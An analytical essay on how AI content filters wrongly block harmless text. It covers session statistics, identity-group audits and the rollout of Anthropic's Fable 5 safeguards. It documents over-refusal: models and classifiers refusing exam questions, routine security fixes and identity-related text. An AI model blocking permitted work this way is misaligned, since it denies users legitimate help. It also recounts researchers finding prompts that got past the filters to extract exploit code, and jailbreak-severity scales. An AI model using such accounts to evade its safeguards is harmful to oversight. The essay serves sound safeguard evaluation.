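People who work with a chatbot for an afternoon care about the chance that a filter will interrupt them at least once. If each exchange has a chance p of being blocked, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in n exchanges is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Rate per exchange | 10 exchanges | 30 exchanges | 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
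| 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

Most people will rarely notice a filter that wrongly blocks 0.05% of exchanges. At 5%, almost four in five sessions of 30 exchanges contain a wrongful block.

But real exchanges aren't independent, partly because people tend to stay on one topic. Suppose 1% of sessions are about a subject on which the filter wrongly blocks 5% of exchanges, and the filter never blocks anything else. The average is still 0.05% per exchange. With 30 exchanges per session, 79% of the sessions on that subject contain a block, but only 0.8% of all sessions do. If exchanges were independent, 1.5% of all sessions would contain one.

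Independence also fails because flagged text can stay in the conversation. A chatbot normally processes the earlier messages again with each new request, and an exchange classifier evaluates the new answer in that context. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. Some of that input was probably files or instructions, but the new answer was still a small part of the text in a typical exchange. If a student attaches a toxicology paper and a phrase in it triggers the filter, the same phrase can trigger it again when the student asks about formatting references.

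For a given block rate, repeated blocks within a session reduce the share of sessions affected. That share equals the average number of blocks per session divided by the average number per affected session. At a block rate of 0.05% per exchange, 100 sessions of 30 exchanges contain 1.5 blocks on average. If a first block typically leads to seven more, each affected session has about eight blocks, so only about 0.2% of sessions are affected. Far fewer people have a problem than a calculation that treats blocks as independent would predict, but for those people the chatbot becomes close to unusable until they start a new conversation.

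Users' reactions also affect the count. Someone who rephrases a blocked question twice without success adds three blocks for one missing answer. With fallback, a single block can lead to many weaker answers. To convert a rate per session, such as the one Anthropic gave when it launched Fable 5, into a rate per exchange, one must therefore know how the blocks cluster. A provider can avoid assumptions about clustering by counting affected sessions directly and reporting how many blocks each one contained.

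### Crediting a block to a layer

A provider that wants to reduce wrongful blocks has to know which layer causes them. The simplest method is to attribute each one to the first filter that fired, which ordinary logs already record. This method tends to overstate the input filter's role, because that filter runs before the others can block.

Suppose an input filter and an output filter together cause 100 wrongful blocks. The input filter stops 70 requests, and the output filter stops 30 answers to requests that the input filter passed. The provider replays the 70 blocked requests with the input filter switched off. The output filter blocks 45 of the new answers, the model refuses 5 requests, and 20 answers get through.

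| Method | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| First filter to fire | 70 | 30 |
| Only filter to fire | 25 | 30 |
| Answers restored by removing that filter | 20 | 30 |

Counting a block against a filter only when no other filter would fire leaves out the 45 exchanges that both filters would block. Replaying the requests with one filter turned off also leaves out the 5 that the model would refuse anyway, so it best predicts what users would gain if the provider removed that filter. Replaying costs more, and the provider should replay each request several times because a model's answers vary.

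Removing one layer at a time can still make every layer look harmless. In the example, removing each filter separately restores a total of only 50 answers, but removing both at once restores 95. If five filters all wrongly block the same answers, removing any one of them restores nothing. A provider that tested each filter this way could conclude that none does any damage and keep all five.

One solution is to remove the filters in every possible order and average what each removal restores. Removing the input filter restores 20 answers if it is removed first and 65 if it is removed second, for an average of 42.5. Removing the output filter restores 30 if it is removed first and 75 if it is removed second, for an average of 52.5. The averages add up to 95, the total restored by removing both. SHAP, the method Hartmann and colleagues used to find which words caused false positives, is based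 on the same idea. With many layers there are a very large number of orders, so a provider would have to try a random sample.

Replays are also the only one of these methods that can explain blocks like the 23 extra refusals that Alotaibi and Ahmed found. No safeguard refused those prompts when tested alone, so the provider can find the cause only by removing layers from the complete system.

For a cascade, the provider also has to specify what happens when a stage is missing. Without the separate classifier, Anthropic's final system could refuse everything the probe flags, which would raise its refusal rate from 0.05% to about 5.5%, or apply a stricter threshold to the probe's score. Without the probe, the classifier would have to check all traffic and make the decision alone. If the provider stores both scores for each block, it can at least see whether the probe, the classifier or only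 their weighted average was above the threshold.

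## Language-model filters and text about identity groups

Researchers have tested how several filters that developers use with language models treat text about identity groups. They mostly find that the filters flag harmless text about some groups more often than other harmless text, but which groups are most affected depends on the test texts.

### Television as a test of what a filter should allow

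To measure wrongful blocks, researchers need texts that a filter should allow, and paying people to label thousands of them is expensive. Popular television shows are a cheap alternative because they already have age ratings and a wide audience. In *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) used 100 popular American shows to test OpenAI's moderation service. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of 1,392 episodes, then ran these scripts and 81 real ones through the service.

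The service flagged 69% of the real scripts and about 18% of the generated ones, mostly for violence. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, although OpenAI required ChatGPT's users to be at least 13. The real scripts were probably flagged more often partly because they were longer. They averaged 11,728 words, compared with only a few hundred for the generated ones, so they had far more chances to trigger the filter. ChatGPT sometimes only added a warning to flagged text, so users didn't always lose it.

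Mahomed and colleagues also compared episodes that viewers had tagged with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", but there were too few to draw conclusions. Three of the same researchers then helped run a much larger audit focused on identity.

### Five services and nine groups

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, Llama Guard, Claude, and the moderation services from Google and OpenAI. Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to judge whether text is safe, and the researchers used a version hosted by OctoAI. They gave Claude a moderation prompt that Anthropic suggests to developers. That prompt is separate from the classifiers that Anthropic runs around Claude, so the results don't show what those classifiers would block.

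The texts came from seven datasets. Four contain a total of 543,859 online comments and other short texts. The other three contain a total of 23,722 texts that are closer to what people might ask a language model to write. These three are OpenAI's moderation dataset, a set of film plots, and a set of television episode summaries. Proebsting and colleagues counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode TV-14 or lower. This seems reasonable, since a plot summary is usually milder than the film.

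They sorted the texts into nine overlapping groups: women, men, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disability. For each group they calculated a suppression ratio, the group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means the service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group as often as acceptable texts in general. For example, Claude wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable texts in the three newer datasets but 24.7% of those about men, a ratio of 2.96.

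Google and Perspective return scores instead of flags, so the researchers compared median scores for these two services. They took each harmless text's highest score in any category, then divided the group's median by the median for all harmless texts. OpenAI's service returns both flags and scores. The table shows the group with the highest ratio for each service.

| Service | Comments and short texts | Summaries and OpenAI's dataset |
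|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

Perspective did best, but ratios based on scores can't be compared with ratios based on flags. In OpenAI's two rows, for example, the ratio for non-Christian texts in the newer datasets was 0.57 by scores and 4.35 by flags. The median score describes a typical text, while flags depend on the few texts with the highest scores. OpenAI flagged only about 3% of the harmless texts in these datasets, so the median depends very little on the flagged ones.

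Google's ratio is also flawed because the researchers took the highest score in any category, including neutral topics such as "Health" and "Religion & Belief". A film plot about a rabbi could therefore get a high score because Google's service correctly classified it as being about religion. A developer could ignore that category, in which case the score would not cause the plot to be blocked.

A ratio also doesn't measure how common errors are. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard each flagged about 20% of the harmless comments and short texts. The paper's figure of 60% for Claude must be a mistake, because with a ratio of 1.97 it would mean that Claude flagged 118% of the harmless texts about white people. In the largest dataset, Claude flagged 12,407 of 19,574 harmless comments about white people, or 63%. The ratio there was 1.96, which implies an overall rate of about 32%.

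### What the services flagged, and why

Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts per service from each type of data. Among the comments and short texts, politics was the most common theme for every service except Perspective, appearing in 42 of OpenAI's 50 texts and 35 of Claude's. In the newer datasets, the most common theme was usually violence, often from the plots of crime or action shows. But 34 of Llama Guard's 50 texts fitted none of the researchers' categories, including a summary of a cartoon in which two characters team up to win a racing tournament.

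Blocking some of the political comments may not have been an error. The datasets' labels mostly recorded whether a comment was toxic, but Claude's prompt also included instructions to block harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories. Judge Reed raised the same objection to the tests of AOL's web filter, because that filter also blocked violence. Some labels are also doubtful. One comment that counted as harmless alleged a plot to eliminate Europeans through immigration, and it was reasonable for Llama Guard to flag it.

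The reasons for flagging differed by group. Services that report categories were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about LGBT or straight people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A single toxicity score would hide these differences and make it harder for developers to find the right training examples to correct each one.

The researchers also estimated the effect of each identity while adjusting for the other identities, the length of the text, the type of dataset and the presence of slurs. Only text about non-Christian religions was more likely to be wrongly flagged on every service. Its odds of a wrongful flag were 3.1 times as high with OpenAI's service, 3.8 times with Claude and 5.4 times with Llama Guard.

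The paper names straight and Christian texts as the two exceptions to over-flagging. The results for straight texts fit this fairly well. Their odds of a wrongful flag were about 40% lower with Claude and not significantly different with OpenAI's service or Llama Guard, although Perspective gave them slightly higher scores. The results for Christian texts were more mixed, with lower odds with Claude and Llama Guard but 25% higher odds with OpenAI's service. Texts about disability could almost count as a third exception, because their odds were lower with both OpenAI's service and Llama Guard.

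The researchers analyzed the template sentences from Dixon and colleagues separately to see how much of the problem came from the identity words themselves. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, and the service wrongly flagged almost none of the sentences about most groups. The exceptions were LGBT people, with a ratio of 3.59, and straight people, with 1.83, though the ratio for LGBT people reflects only 79 wrongly flagged sentences out of about 7,500, or 1%. Claude's ratio of 5.15 for white people is more serious, because Claude wrongly flagged about a third of those sentences.

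The templates also show that training on simple sentences may not help much with real ones. OpenAI's ratio for non-Christian religions was 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 across all the comments and short texts.

### How men came to have the worst ratio

Men have the highest ratio in the audit, 5.05, although one might expect filters to affect minorities most. Much of this result probably comes from the mix of texts.

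The published counts and ratios imply that, among the newer datasets, OpenAI's false positive rate was about 14% on its own moderation dataset, 7% on film plots and 0.3% on the shortest television summaries. Of the 784 texts about men, 714 came from the moderation dataset or the film plots. The overall rate was only 3% because it included many television summaries, few of which the researchers had classed as being about men. Even if the service had treated men like everyone else within each dataset, their combined false positive rate would have been about twice the overall rate or higher.

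No group's ratio exceeded 4.22 on the moderation dataset or 1.64 on the film plots. The combined ratio for men is therefore higher than their ratio in either of these two datasets, which supplied most of the texts about men.

How the researchers chose films for each group also matters. Films about men came largely from lists of films about brothers, fathers, kings and princes, while films about women were ones that passed the Bechdel test, in which two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. Straight films were American romantic comedies that weren't on any LGBT list. It isn't surprising that a filter aimed partly at violence flags romantic comedies less often than films about kings. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to identity alone, because the films also differ in content.

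The results for white people seem to have a different explanation. On the comments and short texts, Llama Guard's ratio was 2.33 for white people and 2.27 for non-white people, so the filter seems to have reacted to discussions of race in general. People who mention white people in a news comment are often arguing about racism or immigration. Claude and OpenAI's service wrongly flagged texts about white people noticeably more often than texts about non-white people, but this could also reflect the content of the comments.

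For three of the datasets, the researchers assigned texts to groups by matching words against lists that included slurs and slang from Wikipedia. Some of the listed words are poor evidence of identity, such as "monkey" and "thief" for Africans and "prick" for men. A text could therefore be assigned to a group because it contained an insult, which also makes a flag more likely. The researchers' adjusted estimates reduce this concern somewhat, since texts with listed slurs or slang didn't have higher odds of a wrongful flag from any of the three services that return flags.

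The word lists had a reported accuracy of 93% to 99.8% when checked against human labels. Accuracy is a weak test here because most comments aren't about any given group. Only about 0.3% of the comments in that dataset were about straight people, so a method that never applied that label would have been about 99.7% accurate.

The services all date from 2024 or earlier and have since changed. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (September 2024) introduced a GPT-4o-based moderation model that the company described as more accurate. Current versions may do better or worse, so the ratios are best read as evidence that commercial filters can have these problems.

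### Web sentences about transgender people

A more recent audit compares training-data filters, which remove web pages before a model learns from them, with guard models such as Llama Guard, which check requests and answers once the model is in use. If both flag the same harmless text about a subject, the model learns less about that subject, and the guard model also blocks some discussion of it.

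In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One of the filters is the Shutterstock list, a blocklist of sexual words. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender and transgender people.

| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Ratio |
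|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | Training-data filter | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.58 |
| Dolma | Training-data filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 0.89 |
| Hatebase | Training-data filter | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.61 |
| HateBERT | Training-data filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.77 |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.46 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.57 |

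All three guards flagged sentences about transgender people roughly one and a half times as often or more. They also flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men, by 12 percentage points for MD-Judge, 11 for Llama Guard and 14 for Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard, however, flagged sentences about non-binary people roughly as often as sentences about men, and MD-Judge flagged them less often than sentences about men.

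These flag rates include sentences that the guards may have been right to flag. They also cover only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had already flagged. Most of the transgender sentences contained a word from the sexual blocklist, compared with about half of the cisgender ones. A guard that reacted only to those words, and treated both groups alike, would have a ratio of 1.58. The ratios for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard are no higher, so the difference in vocabulary could explain their entire gap. Llama Guard's ratio is higher, so something else must have contributed.

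The same selection probably explains the most extreme result in the study. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. But 99.3% of these sentences contained a word from the sexual blocklist, so they can't be representative of what people write about Central America.

A guard that flags sentences for their sexual words could still be wrong, because those words also appear in health advice and film reviews. Stranisci and colleagues measured how closely the guards' decisions matched the blocklist's, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge each scored 0.50, and Llama Guard scored 0.25. These scores are far from perfect agreement, but they suggest that the guards and the blocklist will often remove the same text. Some of that overlap is appropriate because pornographic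 text tends to contain sexual words.

Two students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. For example, they would have kept a description of a film's most compelling characters, a lesbian and a drag queen.

These percentages shouldn't be taken as error rates. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are probably harder to judge than those that every system flagged. The students also weighed the harms of keeping and removing text instead of applying each guard's written policy. One would have kept an advertisement for call girls because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented, but flagging it would be correct under a policy that prohibits such advertisements. The two students agreed on 85% of their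 decisions, but they can't represent the range of people who use these systems.

The guards also received each sentence as if a user had typed it, and might treat it differently in a model's answer.

### General models and dedicated guards

Developers can ask a general-purpose language model to moderate instead of using a dedicated guard. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared the two approaches on about 200 texts from each of several safety benchmarks. The ToxiGen sample had 100 toxic statements about identity groups and 100 harmless ones. The table shows how six general-purpose models did on these statements.

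| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Toxic statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral both flagged a statement that coming out to one's parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo flagged almost no harmless statements, but it also let most of the toxic ones through, including one saying that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, was the best compromise.

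Llama's 94% is probably due in part to the test format. Each model had to choose between two lettered options, one for flagging the text and one for leaving it alone. On a different benchmark, of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama flagged 97%, but only 33% after Hu swapped the letters.

Across six benchmarks, the four dedicated guards flagged between 4% and 19% of the harmless texts, while the general models averaged 33%. Leaving out Llama lowers that average to about 23%, still higher than any guard's rate. Some guards kept false alarms low partly by missing more harmful texts. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of them. WildGuard and Aegis did better than the general models' average on both kinds of error, although each one's training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

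Hu doesn't report the guards' results for ToxiGen separately, so their advantage on statements about identity may be larger or smaller than their overall advantage. Hu also doesn't break the results down by group.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The studies all find that filters still wrongly flag too much harmless text about identity, and that the error rate varies widely between filters. In Hu's test, the general models flagged from 1% to 94% of the same harmless statements, a much wider range than most of the gaps between identity groups.

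Filters repeatedly have trouble with sexual content. Proebsting and colleagues found that services wrongly associated texts about sexual orientation with sexual content. The guards that Stranisci and colleagues tested partly agreed with a blocklist for sexual content, which catches most of the sentences about transgender people in their sample.

Models can make similar mistakes without any filter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 that refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

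The studies' results differ most on which groups lose the most text. In the Common Crawl sentences, all three guards flagged text about women more often than text about men. In the film and television texts and OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's service, Claude and Llama Guard all wrongly flagged text about men more often than text about women. LGBT texts had the highest ratio for Perspective on comments and short texts, but a ratio slightly below 1 for Claude. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies used different texts and only one measured false positives by group.

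*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested directly how much the choice of texts matters. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the identity changed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Gaps in false positives generally shrank under this comparison, while gaps in missed hate speech mostly remained.

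So a large part of the gap in wrongful flags came from what the test sentences said about each group. Such differences in content can still affect users. If people who write about Black history often quote racist language, a filter that can't recognise quotation will block more of their work, even if it treats the word "Black" like any other.

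## Language-model filters and scientific, medical and security work

Scientific and security text is harder to filter than most text about identity because legitimate research can involve the same steps as an attack. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on snake-venom toxins that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter can interpret a request about such toxins correctly and still lack the information needed to decide whether to block it.

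Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic changed the model's filters several times in the five months after launch and published figures for most of the changes.

### From the June launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It extended the block to most of biology and chemistry because it was worried about well-resourced groups and because its models could now carry out some real scientific tasks. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that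 could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic expected its safeguards to block some harmless questions too. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it was already working on improvements. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks.

Scientists fared much worse than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's accuracy was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which implies that the model refused roughly two in five questions. These are exam questions, so very few of the refusals could have prevented harm.

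Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past the safeguards and led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

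Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In tests of the version introduced on August 6, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across the company's products. Anthropic expected users to notice this mostly in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, though by then to the newer Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026)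 reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and that one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after the update.

The 85% reduction applied only to biology fallbacks, so the effect on total fallbacks depended on what people used each product for. If biology accounted for 80% of fallbacks in one product and 10% in another, the same improvement would cut their totals by 68% and 8.5% respectively.

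Changes to the cybersecurity safeguards followed on September 1 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. Part of the drop came from a new policy that let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, after recording roughly 55% fewer blocks in early testing. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong and directs professionals in those fields to apply for access to Mythos.

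### What the percentages measure

All of these changes probably helped legitimate users, but it is hard to tell how much. News reports such as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* repeat the company's percentages, which the company describes in more than one way.

The August announcement applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks. By September, Anthropic was applying it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims can't both be right if many of the original fallbacks involved advanced research, because the classifier still blocks most advanced research.

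The September launch post also calls the 60% a reduction in false positives, and attributes it partly to allowing searches for vulnerabilities. But Fable 5's filters blocked those searches on purpose, so allowing them can't reduce false positives as that month's system card defines them. It does reduce collateral suppression, which is what matters to a programmer looking for bugs.

The baseline is also unclear. The launch post compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the stricter ones from July. If, for example, the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150 per thousand sessions, a 60% cut would leave 60, only 40% below the June level.

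A filter can also block less legitimate content because it catches less harmful content, so each figure needs to be accompanied by evidence on how much harm the filter missed. The table shows what Anthropic reported.

| Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence on missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| June launch | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | No harmful answers in one outside partner's single-request tests; no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty |
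| July return | More blocks in routine coding; no figure | New classifier stops the reported technique over 99% of the time |
| August biology update | 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session | Classifiers fired consistently in cyber capability tests; no critical-severity jailbreak found |
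| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks in early testing | Safeguards as robust as before, according to the company |

A universal jailbreak is a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Searching for one is a good way to test how well a filter resists attack, and the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test before launch. But a filter can be hard to trick and still miss ordinary harmful requests, so recall has to be measured separately.

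The evidence for September is the most reassuring. Anthropic reports that the classifiers fired so consistently in its tests of cyberattack skills that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that takes over after a block. But those tests use unmistakable attack tasks, and any harm the looser filter lets through is more likely to come from borderline requests. The evidence for August is the weakest, since "generally trigger" could describe a filter that catches 99% of dangerous biology requests or one that catches 85%.

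### When to block content that is probably harmless

Whether a filter should block something depends on how likely it is to be harmful and on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless answer, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking does damage only if the answer was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. The expected cost of letting the answer through is p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

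p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which is the same as

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Spam researchers used the same threshold, but with a single weight λ instead of a separate weight for each type of error. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/10,001, or just under 0.01%. The filter should then block an answer that is 99.99% likely to be harmless.

Near the threshold, however, blocking achieves very little on balance. Suppose each of a million answers has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, and missing a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one. Blocking them all stops 100 harmful answers, which is worth as much as avoiding 1,000,000 wrongful blocks, but it causes 999,900 wrongful blocks. The net gain equals 100 wrongful blocks avoided. If a miss were only 9,000 times as bad, the provider would do better to let all million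 through.

Nobody can defend a ratio like 10,000 with much precision. If a wrongful block wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, a ratio of 10,000 implies that a miss does $10,000 of harm. That is far too low for an answer that makes a pandemic possible, but C_miss is an average over all harmful answers, and most of them don't lead to any attack.

The rule also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which is difficult to check when they are so small. With a ratio of 10,000, for example, the August biology update was worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the requests it newly allowed were harmful. To be 95% confident of this, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 30,000 such requests and find no harmful ones. Anthropic has enough traffic for this sample, but it would need reviewers who can recognise a disguised weapons question.

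### Anthropic's case for a margin

Anthropic argues that one of the main reasons for a wide safety margin in biology is that sophisticated actors know beneficial and harmful research look alike, and can disguise a dangerous task as an ordinary project. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. If such actors use a model, a harmless-looking request is weaker evidence of a harmless purpose. Anthropic's tests also suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere.

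Timing was another reason for the broad filter. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Instead, a novelist or an accountant could use Fable 5 in June, while a biologist mostly got answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model before the launch. This argument is strong because the realistic alternative for biologists was no access to Fable 5 at all. But it justifies the broad filter only as a temporary measure. The 85% drop within two months suggests that much of the original over-blocking came from haste and that Anthropic could fix it without solving the deeper problem of disguised intent.

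The company also presents the margin as a buffer against jailbreaks, since a minor jailbreak reaches only content that is probably harmless. It says the Amazon researchers' technique was a minor jailbreak because it produced only routine defensive work that other models could do, which would mean the buffer worked as designed.

The response to the breach makes this argument less convincing in practice. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the behaviour, to the detriment of ordinary programmers. A buffer is useful only if people tolerate some intrusions into it. If every intrusion leads to a wider filter, the provider ends up protecting the buffer as strictly as the dangerous content behind it, and the buffer keeps growing. To address this, Anthropic has proposed an industry scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much capability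 they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them, and how easy they are to discover. The Amazon technique would presumably have rated low for added capability. Agreeing on the scale before the next breach could spare legitimate users another overreaction.

### Costs to defenders and researchers

Critics' most obvious complaint is that a small number of people bear most of the burden. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that legitimate security prompts triggered Fable 5's filters far more often than 5% of the time. The triggers included impact analysis and mentions of CVEs, the standard catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities. The practitioner mistook Anthropic's 5% for a false positive rate, but the company's figure is an average over everyone's sessions, so the observation doesn't conflict with it.

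Some of the blocks had little to do with what the user typed. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the disease-modelling researcher Mike Famulare reported that Claude Code could switch models on the first message. This is likely because the classifiers also check files and stored memory, and a disease modeller's files contain many references to pathogens.

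The techtipsy blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a more serious loss. In November, a software engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product they were building. Claude Code found one problem that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer turned to GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which demonstrated the vulnerability, helped to fix it and confirmed that the fix worked. In this case the block wasted only time and goodwill, but a less persistent engineer might have left the vulnerability unfixed. In security, C_block can therefore include the damage from an attack that a blocked fix would have prevented, which raises the threshold.

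techtipsy also argues that the filters barely inconvenience criminals, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. The threshold rule can take this into account. Let r be the share of the harm that a block actually prevents, after allowing for people who get the same help elsewhere. The condition for blocking becomes

p × r × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block.

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, but attackers can get 90% of the benefit from another model, r is 0.1 and the blocking threshold rises from about 0.01% to about 0.1%. Content that is 99.95% likely to be harmless should then get through. For the behaviour in the Amazon report, r was close to zero because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so under this rule there was almost no reason to block that behaviour for its own sake.

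But the argument is weaker for abilities that other models lack. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. An attacker forced to use Opus 5 would lose real capability, though open-weight models may close the gap. The argument is also weaker for biology if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 offers help unavailable elsewhere. The critics seem to be right about routine security work and elementary biology, and probably wrong about the most dangerous tasks.

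Providers can also lose business over wrongful blocks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce wrongful blocks, although customers who leave can't tell it which blocks were wrong.

### What a weaker answer costs

Fallback is the remedy that most Fable users encounter. It is clearly better than an error message, but it can still waste much of the advantage that people pay for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards must have diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The gap of about five percentage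 points is only a rough estimate of how much diversion lowered the pass rate on those tasks, because they may have been harder or easier than the others.

The launch of Fable 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison, because Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Some of the gap between Mythos and Fable may be chance, but at face value the safeguards removed more than half of the model's lead over Opus 5. Blocked cybersecurity tasks went to Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5, so a developer who expects frequent blocks might do better using Opus 5 from the start.

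Fallback can also cost money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, the company charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It charges separately for the answer from Opus, with a credit that covers part of the extra cost. A toxicologist with a legitimate question can therefore pay for both a refusal and a weaker answer. Equivalent blocks in cybersecurity are free, because Anthropic charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. This implies that as of September the rate was higher in cybersecurity than in biology.

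Developers who build on the model have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, their users get no answer when a request is blocked. In Anthropic's apps, a user who switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps, but users don't know which words to change.

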